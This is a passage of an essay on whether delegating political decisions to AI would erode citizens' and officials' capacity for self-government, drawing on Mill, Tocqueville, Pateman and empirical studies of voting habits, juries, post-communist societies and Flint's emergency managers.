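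Research on individual AI users provides slight evidence of this difference. *Don't Tread on Me* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reports that older users fare better than younger ones, presumably because experience has made them sceptical enough to question what the AI tells them. If that is the reason, studying today's veteran legislators would be a poor way to test whether the capacity for self-government fades without use.

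A society can also lose civic capacity that no individual member has. Parties, associations and newspapers have membership lists, archives, trained successors and reputations that give them access to ministers. If these organizations close, their former members may be as capable as before but unable to do much alone. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, which introduces a paper its author wrote with the political scientist Hahrie Han, argues that many people in AI would prefer a democracy without the politics. People who think of democracy as adding up individual opinions will tend to overlook this kind of loss.

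In *Democracy in America*, Alexis de Tocqueville explained how such organisations depend on having something to decide. He was a French magistrate who toured the United States in 1831, and he was struck by how many newspapers it had. A newspaper brought together scattered people with a common purpose, and they kept it alive. He thought Americans needed so many newspapers because they ran so many local affairs, and that a few would have been enough if all they did was elect a Congress. By the same reasoning, a local paper in a town that leaves its decisions to an AI system has less to report and fewer readers who need to know it. But local papers have been closing for other reasons, so it would be hard to tell how much AI had contributed.

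### Mill's argument against the good despot

In the middle of the nineteenth century, people often said that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill tried to refute this without denying that the despot would govern well. He granted good laws, able officials, sound courts, and taxes as light and fair as circumstances allowed. He noted that this was a great deal to grant, because the monarch would have to be "all-seeing", with detailed and correct information about every branch of administration in every district, and would have only 24 hours a day to deal with it. But he thought his argument did not depend on this difficulty, and asked what would follow if someone overcame it.

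The country would then have one superhumanly active mind managing the affairs of a passive people. "What sort of human beings can be formed under such a regimen?" Mill asked. He argued that thinking is work, and that all but a few people will do it only if they expect it to have some practical use. Under a despot they can at most make suggestions, and only people with an established reputation can hope to be heard. The rest have no reason to study questions they will never help decide, or to train for posts they will never hold.

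Mill allowed that scholars would go on with their science, the state would train its officials, and private life would still call for some practical sense. But he thought everyone else would know public affairs only as people who "have never handled a tool" know a craft.

Mill also believed that people become attached to what they do things for, so those with nothing to do for their country would stop caring about it. They would accept the government's failures much as they accept bad weather, and turn to comfort and amusement. Within a few generations the nation would decline, and it might be conquered by a neighbour that had kept more of its energy.

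Mill wrote that "the despotism of Augustus prepared the Romans for Tiberius." Augustus, the first Roman emperor, ruled fairly mildly, and his successor Tiberius was harsher. Mill thought the Romans would probably have had the spirit to rebel against Tiberius if nearly two generations of mild rule had not drained it. He concluded that in an advanced country a good despotism does more harm than a bad one, because people relax more under it.

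Mill's point about motive is the most convincing part of his argument, and the history is the least convincing. Augustus had ended decades of civil war, so many Romans may have put up with Tiberius for fear of another one, and the emperor also had the army. Rich families had done most of the governing under the republic, so ordinary Romans had less of a habit of self-government to lose than Mill implies. His picture of where decline ends rests on a stereotype of "Oriental" peoples as stagnant, which is not evidence. However, the warning about successors does not depend on the Roman example. If good government makes people less able to resist, any bad government that follows can do more harm. With AI, the successor could be a faulty update, a new owner or a minister who changes the system's goal.

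One remedy is for the despot to educate the people. Mill replied that any education fit for human beings makes them want to control their own affairs, and gave the example of the leading French philosophers of the eighteenth century, who had been taught by Jesuits. A despot who educated his people would therefore lead them to want him gone. If the same is true of AI, it helps the case of AI's supporters, since children who learned from an AI tutor to weigh evidence would grow up wanting a say in tax law. But well-educated people can also be content to leave a subject to others, as most are with interest rates. Mill's argument depends on people resenting a master, and they may not feel that way about a system they find helpful.

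Mill also made an exception for emergencies, when he thought a free people could grant absolute power for a strictly limited time, provided the dictator used all of it to remove obstacles to their freedom. His models were Solon and Pittacus, two lawgivers of ancient Greece. Under this exception, a country that had lost its tax office in a war could let an AI system assess everyone's taxes for three years while the country trained new officials to take over. Without that training, the arrangement would fail Mill's test, however well the system collected the money.

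### How far an AI system resembles the despot

AI makes Mill's supposition of a good despot more realistic in one respect than it was in 1861. An AI system could read the reports from every district, which no monarch could do. Mill's practical doubt about the good despot may therefore no longer apply. He thought his case could stand without that doubt, but it would then rest entirely on his argument about character.

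Mill's despotism and delegation to AI differ most in their use of force. Mill's despot allows the people no voice and makes disobedience a crime. Citizens who delegate to an AI system could keep their votes, their newspapers and their right to object, and merely come to feel that there was no point in using them. That would be much milder and probably easier to reverse, since nobody would arrest them for starting again. But a ban at least gives people something to fight against. Mill predicted that if a half-hearted despot permitted a free press and elected councils, public opinion would sooner or later clash with him and win, but this can happen only if people still form opinions about public affairs.

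A more recent example has the same weakness. Andrew Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* (2025), points to the Soviet Union, where by the 1970s many citizens had learned that nothing they did would influence the bureaucracy. When Mikhail Gorbachev began to open up the government in 1985, many of them struggled to take part constructively. But the Soviet state imprisoned people for organising against it, so the example shows the effects of prohibition and is weak evidence about people who are merely comfortable. The loss was also less lasting than the example suggests, since in 1989 about two million people in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania formed a human chain to demand independence.

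Whether taking part seems pointless should depend on how much authority is delegated to AI. A resident deciding whether to study the town's draft budget can weigh the effort against the chance of changing the draft and the good the change would do. If an AI system has written a better draft, the resident has fewer faults to find, so both the chance and the good are smaller. A chatbot that explains the budget also reduces the effort. When AI only gives advice, this reduction may well be the largest of these changes, as it seems to be for the Vermont legislator Monique Priestley. When the system's decision is binding, the resident has almost no chance of changing it, and a clearer budget cannot make up for that. Mill's reasoning about motive is therefore strongest for binding decisions, and for default decisions that people hardly ever override.

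The argument must also account for why people follow national politics today. One vote among 50 million has almost no chance of deciding who governs, with or without AI, yet millions of people read the news and argue about it. Some do it out of duty, others out of loyalty to a side or because they enjoy it, and these motives might survive delegation. People see practical effects from taking part much more often in small towns, where Tocqueville thought they learned to govern themselves.

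### Tocqueville's schools of liberty

Tocqueville wrote that "town-meetings are to liberty what primary schools are to science." The New England townships he described had two or three thousand inhabitants and nineteen principal offices, from the treasurer to the road surveyors. Anyone who refused to serve in one had to pay a fine. Elected "selectmen" handled routine business, but to build a school, they had to call the voters together, explain the need and the probable cost, and let the meeting choose the site and approve the money. Any ten citizens could also demand a meeting to consider their own proposal.

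Tocqueville thought small decisions taught citizens more than large ones. He observed that it is hard to interest a man in the fate of the state, but if someone proposes to run a road past the end of his land, he sees at once how public business affects his own. He then discovers that he needs his neighbours' support and will have to help them in return. This matters for AI because minor administrative decisions look like the safest ones to delegate. If a government left every major question to its citizens but automated decisions about roads, permits and bus routes, it might take away the practice that prepares them for the major ones.

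Like Mill, Tocqueville was willing to suppose that a remote authority would manage the villages better, and said he would still prefer local rule. But he did not believe that it would do better among people as well informed as the Americans. He praised their schools and roads, though he admitted that they neglected many useful projects and left others unfinished. He also observed that the more a central government does, the more skilled it becomes and the less capable the localities are, so comparing the two increasingly favours centralisation. A council that relies on an AI planner for ten years and then tests it against its own staff will have the same problem. It would learn more if it kept a record of how the staff performed at the start.

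Tocqueville's observations of America can show that the capacity for self-government and its practice go together, but not that the practice creates the capacity. He himself wrote that the New Englanders' political education was already complete when they landed. If so, the settlers may have held town meetings because they were already good at self-government, and the meetings may have taught them little. He also noted that townships had less power further south, where knowledge was less widespread, which is consistent with causation in either direction.

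In his later chapters, Tocqueville described a kind of oppression he could not name. A power that is "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild" stands over a crowd of equal and isolated people. It secures their pleasures, manages their main concerns and keeps them in permanent childhood. It seldom forces anyone to act, but its small, uniform rules constantly hinder people from acting for themselves. He thought such a government could keep the outward forms of freedom, including elections, while citizens consoled themselves that they had chosen their own guardians. This kind of rule is closer than that of Mill's despot to a democracy that delegates its decisions to AI, because no ruler has to seize power. Tocqueville did not think it inevitable, and hoped that local self-government, a free press, strong courts and associations would guard against it.

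### Pateman and participation as training

Tocqueville and Mill both assumed that taking part in government educates people. Carole Pateman turned this into a general theory in *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970). She treated participation as a system that produces both decisions and people who are more capable of making them. These people then take part more readily and ably, which sustains the system. On this account, judging a parliament only by the quality of its laws ignores its effect on people's ability to make decisions.

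Political efficacy, a person's sense of being able to influence public affairs, is an important part of the argument. Pateman argued that people develop it wherever they have a real say, and above all at work, where they spend so much of their lives. Workers do not have a real say when a friendly manager asks for their opinions but keeps the decision to himself. Likewise, a public consultation on an AI system's plan would not give people a real say if nothing they said could change the plan.

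If participation sustains itself, a decline in participation presumably does too, because people who take part less feel less able to, and so take part even less. The theory does not establish how fast participation would grow or decline, or whether the change would soon level off. Pateman admitted that there was too little information about workplaces with participation at every level to test some of her claims properly. Researchers have since measured the effects of participation in many settings, with mixed results. Supporters of delegation can take some comfort from the theory, since it implies that a country could hand some of its lawmaking to AI and keep its people in practice through decisions they make at work, as long as it did not let AI run the workplaces as well.

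### Capacity dissolution

*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026), by Kai Yao of the University of Edinburgh, updates the argument by supposing that the AI works perfectly. Once people have given this imagined system a goal, limits and a role, it chooses effective means and makes no errors of fact, safety or fairness. But it has no authority to decide which goals to pursue or whose interests count. Yao then asks what people would still need to learn, and lists five capacities: setting goals, giving reasons, contesting decisions, refusing or revising an arrangement, and taking part in shared practices.

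Yao calls the loss of these capacities "capacity dissolution". The decisions keep coming, and may even improve, but the people and institutions that rely on them can no longer explain, challenge or repair them. This differs from deskilling, in which professionals lose their skill because a machine does the work. Dissolution can happen even while specialists keep their skills and people still have a formal route of appeal. It sets in when "each link assumes that another link still understands the work". For example, a passenger asks a councillor why her bus no longer stops at the hospital. The councillor asks the transport officer, who refers him to the company that runs the planning system, and the company replies that the council set the goal. All of them are telling the truth, but none has given the passenger a reason for the change that she could dispute.

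Yao also explains why an institution might not notice this decline. A good policy memo used to be evidence that its author had understood the alternatives, and a good amendment suggested that somebody in the member's office had read the bill. Now that AI can write both, a parliament's paperwork could improve even as its members and staff understand less. Each successful delegation also takes away a chance for people to learn to supervise the next one. Yao therefore wants institutions to look beyond the accuracy and fairness of each decision and ask "what repeated reliance teaches people not to do".

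Losing a skill through disuse is often harmless, since hardly anyone now needs to grind grain or navigate by the stars. Yao also warns against preserving old routines for their own sake, because many of them excluded people. The loss matters when the practice has serious consequences, when others take the output as a sign of human judgement, and when the people affected need reasons or a way to object. Lawmaking meets all three conditions. AI can also teach the capacities that Yao wants to protect if it asks councillors to state their aims and then argues against those aims, instead of giving them a finished plan.

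The paper is a conceptual analysis, mostly about education, and does not measure any loss of capacity. Yao's central assumption is that a perfect AI has no authority over goals. This settles part of the dispute in advance, because it follows almost at once that people must remain able to set goals. Someone who believes that a well-made AI would choose better goals than voters do will reject the assumption. For that person, the argument may instead have to be that self-rule has value apart from its results.

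### Whether citizens need this capacity

The economist Joseph Schumpeter gave the best-known reason for thinking that citizens need very little capacity for self-government. In a book of the early 1940s, he defined democracy as a method for choosing leaders. As Pateman presents his view, democracy requires competing leaders and an electorate that votes from time to time, and is not connected with any particular character in its citizens. By this definition, a country could hand most of its policy to AI and be as democratic as before, so long as voters could dismiss the politicians in charge.

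Tocqueville doubted that people who had entirely given up the habit of governing themselves could choose their governors well. A follower of Schumpeter could answer that voters can judge a government's results without knowing how to govern. That is fair when the results are quick and plain, but voters who saw only the rising number of homes under the imaginary housing act would have re-elected the minister whose definition was making families wait longer. Competing leaders also need rival policies. An opposition party that wants to attack an AI-written budget must have its own economists or ask the same system for an alternative. Even on Schumpeter's view, some people still need civic capacity, though perhaps only a few thousand, mostly in parties and the press.

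The philosopher Jason Brennan makes a more hostile objection in *Against Democracy* (2016). He divides citizens into hobbits, who know and care little about politics, hooligans, who follow it the way fans follow a team, and vulcans, who weigh the evidence calmly. Mill hoped that political participation would turn hobbits into vulcans, but Brennan thinks it mostly turns them into hooligans, making them dislike their opponents more and reason worse. He defends epistocracy, which is rule by those most likely to decide correctly. If he is right about participation, letting AI take over some political work could make people kinder and more reasonable.

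Brennan's charge is mainly about judgement. A person can become more biased while learning more facts, turning up more often and organising better, so participation might strengthen the other four parts of civic capacity while damaging judgement. Even this bias can be useful, because hooligans work hard to find the other side's mistakes. A nation of hobbits would be more pleasant to live in, but it would be slow to notice that its AI system had gone wrong. The kind of participation probably matters too. Brennan's hooligans are more like people who cheer for a party than people who have to agree with their neighbours on a site for a school. Tocqueville conceded that elections stir up hostility, but he thought they were worth it: "Freedom engenders private animosities, but despotism gives birth to general indifference."

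### People who already take little part

Citizens of existing democracies may not have much capacity for self-government left to lose. Sorota describes a "paradigm of deference" in which citizens vote every few years, many not at all, and officials and experts decide the rest. Pateman was writing against a school of political scientists who had found in surveys that most citizens took little interest in politics and concluded that wider participation might upset a stable system.

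She replied that apathy is most common among people of low social and economic status. If a lack of interest were simply human nature, it should be about equally common at every level of society. Since it is not, she suspected that some people were learning from institutions that their efforts had no effect. The pattern fits her theory, but it also fits simpler explanations, such as a lack of time and money.

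The objection defeats any claim that delegation would ruin a nation of active citizens, but it is weaker against the narrower worry that the active minority would give up. In a town of 20,000 adults, perhaps 200 go to meetings, read the accounts and write to the paper, and the rest depend on them to raise the alarm. If 150 of the 200 gave up, a survey of the whole town would barely show the change, and election turnout might stay the same. Sorota also sees present-day apathy as a reason for concern, because people who are used to leaving decisions to experts will more easily leave them to AI, and may then find it hard to take control back when the stakes are high.

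### What people would do with the time

Delegation could also give people time for better kinds of civic life. Despite his worries, Sorota thinks AI could free time for deliberation and, through translation and summaries, let many more citizens take part. But most citizens spend very little time on public affairs, so AI would mainly save time for legislators, officials and campaigners. Whether legislators use that time to talk to voters or to pass more bills will depend on what their parties and the voters reward.

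Some people might still give up on the council but keep their ability to organise by joining a choir, a sports club or a charity. Tocqueville's evidence on this is mixed. He believed that people who manage small things together get better at managing large ones, which suggests that the choir would help. But he also called political associations "large free schools" where people learn to combine for any purpose, and reported that wherever governments banned them, other associations were rare too. He was again writing about bans, which might have scared people away from meetings of every kind. A society that merely lost interest in politics might keep its clubs. Those clubs would preserve some parts of civic capacity better than others. If the council's AI system decided to replace the choir's rehearsal hall with a bus depot, the singers would know how to call a meeting but might not know how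 to judge whether the decision was a mistake.

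## Whether taking part in politics makes people better at it

The New Englanders Tocqueville described practised self-government and were good at it, but he could not show that practice had made them good at it. Most statistics on participation have the same problem. People who vote and sit on committees know more about politics than people who don't, but they would probably know more even if they had never taken part. To tell whether practice matters, researchers need to compare groups whose participation differs only because of something unrelated to their political knowledge or skill, such as a letter, a birthday or the weather.

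Most of these studies test whether people gain from more practice, but the argument about atrophy is about losing practice. A habit could form quickly and fade slowly, or the reverse, so the few studies of places where participation suddenly fell deserve extra weight.

### Voting as a habit

The clearest evidence that practice matters comes from voting. Before the US elections of November 1998, Gerber, Green and Shachar randomly chose some of 25,200 registered voters to receive letters or visits urging them to vote (*Voting May Be Habit-Forming*, 2003). The letters and visits raised turnout, and about half of the increase remained at local elections a year later.

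Suppose a campaign brings out 80 extra voters one year and 40 extra the next. If the old letters have no effect of their own by then, the habit formed by voting the first time made those 80 people 50 percentage points more likely to vote again (40/80). For the actual campaign, the research centre J-PAL reports that 63.3 per cent of the people it had induced to vote did so the next time, compared with 16.6 per cent of similar people who had not voted the first time, a gap of 46.7 points.

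Larger studies found smaller effects, some of which lasted much longer. *Is Voting Habit Forming?* (Coppock and Green, 2016) followed people in Michigan who had received letters before a primary election in August 2006. The harshest letter listed which of the recipient's neighbours had voted in the past and promised an updated list after the election. It raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points. Voting in that primary made people 13.5 points more likely to vote in the August 2008 primary and 8.9 points more likely to vote in the August 2012 primary. But after the autumn of 2006, it had no significant effect on whether they voted in November general elections. They seem to have picked up a habit of voting in August primaries rather than of taking part in politics generally.

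Coppock and Green also compared people in 17 states who turned 18 just before an election, and so could vote in it, with people who turned 18 just after. Young people who voted in 2008 because they were just old enough were 12 percentage points more likely to vote in 2012. The effect hardly faded with time. People who had been just old enough to vote in 1992 were still more likely to vote in 2012 than those who had just missed that election, although both groups could vote in every election since. These long-run figures mainly describe people who stayed in the same state, because those who move can't be followed in the records.

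This fits the worry that people who never learn to take part are a bigger problem than people who stop. Some older research that Coppock and Green cite fits it too. American women who reached adulthood before 1920, when many could not yet vote, kept voting at lower rates long after they gained the right. However, these women had also grown up hearing that politics was for men, so lack of practice may explain only part of the gap.

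A study of rain, which keeps some people at home on election day, produced a much larger estimate. *Habit Formation in Voting* (Fujiwara, Meng and Vogl, 2016) compared rainfall and turnout in US counties at presidential elections from 1952 to 2012, and estimated that each point of turnout lost at one election lowers turnout at the next by 0.6 to 1.0 points. If a county's turnout fell by 10 points at one election, the birthday studies would suggest a loss of about 1.2 points at the next, and the rain study a loss of 6 to 10.

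Part of the difference may come from people influencing each other, which Fujiwara and colleagues suggest could be amplifying their estimates. When it rains, a whole neighbourhood votes less, and people who see fewer neighbours voting may feel less need to vote themselves. Comparing two people born three days apart leaves this effect out because they share the same neighbours. Delegation to AI, like rain, would affect whole towns at once. If neighbours do influence each other in this way, the birthday studies probably understate what a town would lose.

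In 2021 some polling stations in Berlin ran out of ballots or closed unlawfully, and voters queued for hours. Kroeper (2026), in *Election Administration Failure Leaves Persistent In-Person Turnout Losses Despite Postal Adaptation*, tracked precincts through eight elections up to 2025 and found that in-person turnout remained about 2 percentage points lower in the affected ones. Some of those voters switched to voting by post, and others may have stayed away because they were angry, so the drop caused by lost voting habits was probably smaller than 2 points.

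### When the law makes people vote

Laws that force people to vote mostly have no lasting effect on turnout after their repeal, which suggests that voting does not become a habit for everyone. The Swiss canton of Vaud enforced compulsory voting from about 1925 to 1948, which raised turnout in federal referendums by 30 points. *Compulsory voting, habit formation, and political participation* (Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid, 2018) reports that the effect disappeared quickly once voting was voluntary again.

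Austria had a similar result on a smaller scale. The state of Carinthia made voting compulsory from 1986 to 1992, while neighbouring Salzburg never did. Gaebler, Potrafke and Roesel (2019), in *Compulsory Voting and Political Participation*, compared 65 municipalities near the border. The law raised turnout by 3.5 percentage points, but the gain disappeared entirely after repeal. In Brazil, where voting is voluntary at 16 and compulsory at 18, *Is compulsory voting habit-forming?* found only a boost among first-time compulsory voters that faded as they grew older.

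Gaebler and colleagues suggest that compulsion replaces people's own reasons for voting, so they have few left once the law ends. But the Michigan letters also pressured people, by threatening to embarrass them in front of their neighbours, and those voters were still turning out in August six years later. Another explanation is that a law brings out the least interested citizens, who may be the hardest to turn into regular voters. Coppock and Green found that voting forms a stronger habit among people who were already inclined to vote.

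Most of a town relies on a small minority who are active in politics. If these people, who are the most inclined to take part, also gain the most from practice, they may lose the most when an AI system takes over the decisions that used to bring them to meetings. No study has tested this directly, and they might find something else to be active about.

### Voting without learning

Civic capacity involves more than turning up to vote, and the evidence that voting teaches people anything about politics is much weaker. Loewen, Milner and Hicks (2008) tested the idea in *Does Compulsory Voting Lead to More Informed and Engaged Citizens?*, using students at a Montreal college during the 2007 Quebec election. They offered each student 25 dollars to fill in two surveys, but told a randomly chosen group that they had to vote as well to get the money. If having to vote makes people prepare for it,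 these students should have ended the campaign knowing more than the others.

*The Paradox of Compulsory Voting* (2007), the longer report of the experiment, found that students who had to vote knew hardly more about politics than the others. They answered 43 per cent of the political questions correctly, against 40 per cent for the others. The two groups discussed politics equally often. The only hint of an effect was that the students who had to vote followed the news on 2.43 days a week instead of 2.05. But only 121 students finished the study, and their scores varied so much that the effect on knowledge could be anything from a small loss to a gain of about ten points. Few of the students who had not planned to vote stayed to the end, though they had the most to learn.

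Later studies with far more people reached the same answer with more confidence. Holbein and Rangel (2020), in *Does voting have upstream and downstream consequences?*, used exact birth dates in two countries and found that neither the right nor the duty to vote changed young people's interest in politics, political knowledge or membership of organisations. Holbein, Rangel and colleagues (2023), in *Is Voting Transformative?*, then combined every study they could find that separates the effects of voting from differences in who chooses to vote. People induced to vote went on voting at much higher rates, but their other attitudes and behaviour were "(precisely) no different" from those of people who were not induced. De Leon and Rizzi (2013), in *A Test for the Rational Ignorance Hypothesis*, likewise found no effect on political knowledge among young Brazilians.

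Flanders offers a recent test of what happens when participation falls, which is the case that matters most here. The Belgian region abolished compulsory voting for local elections from 2024, while the rest of the country kept it. Dolan (2026), in *Forcing people to vote doesn’t make them more engaged citizens, study finds*, reports that turnout in Flanders dropped from about 92 per cent in 2018 to about 63 per cent, and elsewhere only from 87 to 84. Two political scientists, Dieter Stiers and Shane Singh, surveyed Belgians four times in 2024, starting with 6,067 people and ending with 2,744. Political interest, knowledge, trust and the sense of being able to influence politics changed in the same way in Flanders as in the rest of Belgium. Even people who said they had stopped voting showed no drop.

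Stiers cautioned that the last survey came right after the first voluntary election. Everyone in Flanders had also voted in national elections four months earlier. The result is good evidence against a sudden collapse, but it can show almost nothing about the effects of a generation of voluntary voting.

These null results are consistent with Mill's account. He tied political learning to practical use, and a single vote among thousands has almost none, so an extra vote should teach people very little. De Leon and Rizzi draw a similar conclusion from the economist Anthony Downs, who predicted that voters would do little to inform themselves. The results still give supporters of delegation an argument. Elections are the only political activity most citizens ever take part in, so if a society kept its elections but gave the rest of policymaking to AI, the average voter might know as much as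 before.

### Juries and a weekend of argument

Jurors have practical influence that voters lack, because twelve people hear the evidence, argue with strangers and make a decision that the state enforces. Courts also create something close to an experiment, since some trials end before the jury can decide. *Civic Awakening in the Jury Room* (Gastil, Deess and Weiser, 2002) compared jurors in Thurston County, Washington, who had reached a verdict with others whose jury had failed to agree or had never begun deliberating. Those who reached a verdict voted more in later elections, after accounting for how often people had voted before. A 2003 University of Washington article put the increase at 10 per cent.

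A larger study, *Jury Service and Electoral Participation* (Gastil, Deess and colleagues, 2008), confirmed this for only some jurors. It matched court records to voting records in several parts of the United States and found that deliberating on a criminal jury raised later turnout among people who had rarely voted. But a seven-state study discussed in *Deliberative Democracy and the American Civil Jury* (Hans, Gastil and Feller, 2014) found no overall gain from serving on civil juries, which settle disputes over matters such as contracts and injuries. Perhaps deciding whether to convict someone feels more like public business than deciding who should pay for a car crash.

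The jury findings give some support to Pateman's view that having a real say in one part of public life encourages people to take part in others. They are less secure than the birthday studies, because a jury that cannot agree may leave its members frustrated as well as less practised at reaching decisions. The comparison could therefore partly measure the harm of a bad experience. Either reading suggests that a public consultation will do little to encourage further participation, and may discourage it, if the AI system's plan passes unchanged.

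The organisers of "America in One Room" tried to produce the benefits of deliberation without giving participants any power. They brought together more than 500 randomly selected registered voters from across the United States for a weekend in 2019. Participants discussed five national issues in small groups and answered survey questions, which a control group also answered without attending. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) report significant differences between the groups about a year later in how people intended to vote and how they actually voted, which they attribute to greater political engagement. People could decline the invitation, though, so those who attended may have been more open to being changed by the event.

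The changes in opinion did not last as long. A teaching page by PolicyEd (2022) describes participants as more moderate in the short run and more active in civil society in the long run, and includes a question for students about why people "ultimately went back to their old views". This suggests that a few days of careful argument can change how much people take part for at least a year, but their opinions for less time. It is debatable whether more moderate views show better judgement. If a parliament delegated most of its work to AI, one weekend of discussion a decade would not be enough to maintain citizens' judgement.

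### What decades of communist rule left behind

Communist governments in Eastern Europe took self-government away from their countries for roughly forty years, which no experiment could do. Citizens there took part constantly by marching, joining official unions and voting in elections with turnout close to 99 per cent. None of this could change who governed, so in Pateman's terms they had no real say.

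In *Communism's Shadow* (2017), Grigore Pop-Eleches and Joshua Tucker used international surveys to compare people in post-communist countries with people elsewhere. On average, citizens of post-communist countries supported democracy and markets less and wanted the state to provide more welfare. These differences were larger among people who had spent more years under communism, especially as adults. In a 2013 article, Pop-Eleches and Tucker had found that post-communist citizens were also much less likely to belong to civic organisations, and that this gap had persisted through two decades of surveys.

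The large effect of adult years under communism is hard to reconcile with the voting studies, in which the timing of a person's 18th birthday still made a difference decades later. If adults can lose their attachment to self-government, experienced citizens are less of a safeguard than they seem. But Pop-Eleches and Tucker mostly measured opinions about how a country should be run, and someone who prefers a strong welfare state may still be able to chair a meeting. Communist governments also taught their ideology in schools and workplaces, which presumably explains some of the results. That teaching has no obvious counterpart in a democracy that lets AI write its tax bills.

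The ability to organise could also return quickly. Solidarity, the independent Polish trade union, was founded in September 1980, after more than three decades of communist rule, and grew to around ten million members within about a year. Poles had the Catholic Church as a meeting place outside the state's control, and a history of strikes to learn from. Their example suggests that people can recover this ability quickly if some institution has preserved some of the practice, but it is less reassuring for a society where no such institution is left.

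### Democracies that perform well earn support

Pop-Eleches and Tucker's findings imply that living in a democracy might strengthen people's attachment to it. Daron Acemoglu, Nicolás Ajzenman and colleagues tested this in *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support* (2021), using surveys from more than 110 countries. They compared people of different ages within the same country, who had lived under democracy for different lengths of time. Those who had lived under it longer tended to support it more, but almost all of the effect came from democracies that had delivered economic growth, peace, public services and control of corruption.

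Supporters of delegation can use this finding. If AI improves hospitals and reduces corruption, a democracy that adopts it should win more loyalty, and one that refuses it to protect civic habits could lose the support it was trying to preserve. The evidence suggests that taking part in politics does not teach citizens to value self-government when their government cannot maintain basic services such as roads.

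People in these surveys came to support the system they credited with the results. Voters may defend elections if they think elected politicians built the good hospitals, but if they credit the AI system, they may question why they need politicians. Good performance could then build support for rule by AI, as it has for democracy. Acemoglu and colleagues studied support for institutions, not people's competence in using them, so their results bear mainly on the belief that taking part matters.

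### Emergency managers in Michigan

Michigan offers a closer example of delegation within a working democracy. When a city or school district was in deep financial trouble, the state could appoint an emergency manager to run it in place of the elected officials. A 2011 law let these managers cancel contracts, sell public property and take over the powers of the mayor and council. Michigan's voters rejected the law in a referendum in November 2012. The next month, the legislature passed a similar law that included public spending, which protected it from another referendum.

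The case for the managers was much like the case for AI. Local politicians had put off hard decisions for years, and an outsider who did not need votes could make them based on the city's finances. The managers did get financial results. Detroit's manager took the city into bankruptcy in 2013, and by the end of 2014 the city had shed about $7 billion of debt. Much of that reduction was due to bankruptcy law, and some of it came from cutting what the city owed its pensioners. Flint's managers closed the city's deficit by 2015 with the help of a $7 million state loan.

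Flint also shows how a decision that looked good on a single measure could go wrong. In April 2014, to save money, the city stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began drawing it from the Flint River. Nobody added chemicals to keep the water from corroding the pipes, and lead leached into people's tap water. At least twelve people died in an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease during the same period. In 2016, a task force appointed by the governor concluded that emergency managers, not elected officials, had decided to switch, but it placed most of the blame for the disaster on the state's environmental regulator.

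Residents noticed the problem without decades of practice, and within weeks they were complaining about the water's colour and smell. They brought bottles of it to public meetings. One mother, LeeAnne Walters, had her tap water tested and contacted an expert at Virginia Tech, whose team then sampled homes across the city. In March 2015 the city council voted seven to one to return to Detroit's water. The manager at the time, Jerry Ambrose, called the vote incomprehensible and ignored it. The state's loan, agreed the next month, barred the city from returning to Detroit's supply without the state's approval. Flint switched back in October 2015, eighteen months after the first complaints.

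After more than three years of appointed rule, people in Flint could still gather evidence, organise and make a sound judgement, but they lacked power. This is evidence against political skills fading quickly. It supports a simpler worry, that a binding decision can do great harm while the people affected protest competently against it. It also suggests that keeping citizens in practice would be of limited use if nobody had to listen to them.

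The damage to accountability lasted longer. In November 2015 Flint's voters removed their mayor, Dayne Walling. He had publicly supported the switch and pressed the button that shut off the old supply, but he had little formal authority for most of the period. Voters still had the habit of punishing failure at elections, but the managers and the officials who appointed them were not on the ballot.

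The takeover's long-run effect on participation is harder to determine. Ashley Nickels's *Power, Participation, and Protest in Flint, Michigan* (2019) describes how it closed the usual routes into local politics but also provoked new groups to organise. Any later change in turnout would be hard to interpret, since the city was losing residents and its people had been poisoned. An emergency manager is a visible outsider whom people can resent. An AI system that produced a decent budget every year might provoke no protest, and so give people less practice at politics than Flint's residents had.

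### Which parts fade, and which come back

The five parts of civic capacity do not respond to practice in the same way, and the evidence for some of them is thin.

| Part of civic capacity | Does practice build it? | How fast does it fade, and does it recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Not through voting. The effect of holding real power is largely untested | No loss in Flanders soon after a large fall in turnout |
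| Judgement | Perhaps briefly, if a weekend of deliberation is a fair test | Participants' views moved back afterwards |
| Habit of taking part | Yes, though often only for similar kinds of election | Some effects last 20 years. Compulsory voters stop almost at once, and jury service can bring rare voters back |
| Belief that it matters | Probably, when people have a real say and the system performs well | No change in Flanders in the short run. Communist rule left effects that lasted for decades |
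| Ability to organise | Probably, but nobody can easily run an experiment on it | Low membership for two decades after communism, yet very fast recovery in Poland in 1980 |

The argument's third premise is true only if at least one of the things a society needs to correct its mistakes declines. The habit of taking part is fairly likely to decline if delegation gives people fewer occasions to do so, and the birthday and rain studies suggest that young people and whole neighbourhoods would be most affected. A general loss of political knowledge or good sense is much less certain. Mill's prediction that the mind of a whole nation would weaken goes well beyond what these experiments have found, though none of them could have detected a decline that took two generations.

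None of the research described here observed people who had delegated political decisions to AI. Fishkin and colleagues' *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* comes closest. It examines whether automated deliberation can make people more thoughtful voters, but the software helps citizens hold a discussion, which gives them more practice. Applying the older findings to AI also requires guessing what people would stop doing. Almost everyone in these studies was an ordinary citizen who spent a few hours a year on politics. If delegation mostly took work away from people who govern full-time, the effects of missing one election would be a poor guide to what they would lose.

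## Whether lawmakers and officials lose skill when AI does the work

Parliamentary lawyers, ministers' advisers and civil servants practise governing every working day, so they have more skill to lose than voters do. Governments also count on them to catch an AI system's mistakes before those mistakes become law, a safeguard that deskilling would weaken. Researchers have looked for deskilling mostly among doctors and students, with conflicting results.

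### How a draft becomes a decision

In a hypothetical transport ministry, AI drafts 200 regulations a year. Four lawyers review the drafts, and the minister signs only what they approve, so formally the ministry has delegated only the drafting. In the first year, one draft in 50 has a serious fault. The lawyers find most of these faults because they spend two days on each draft and used to write regulations themselves.

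Then an upgrade cuts the rate to one in 500. The lawyers now read for 1,000 working days, on average, to find one serious fault. The minister reasonably asks whether they could do something more useful.

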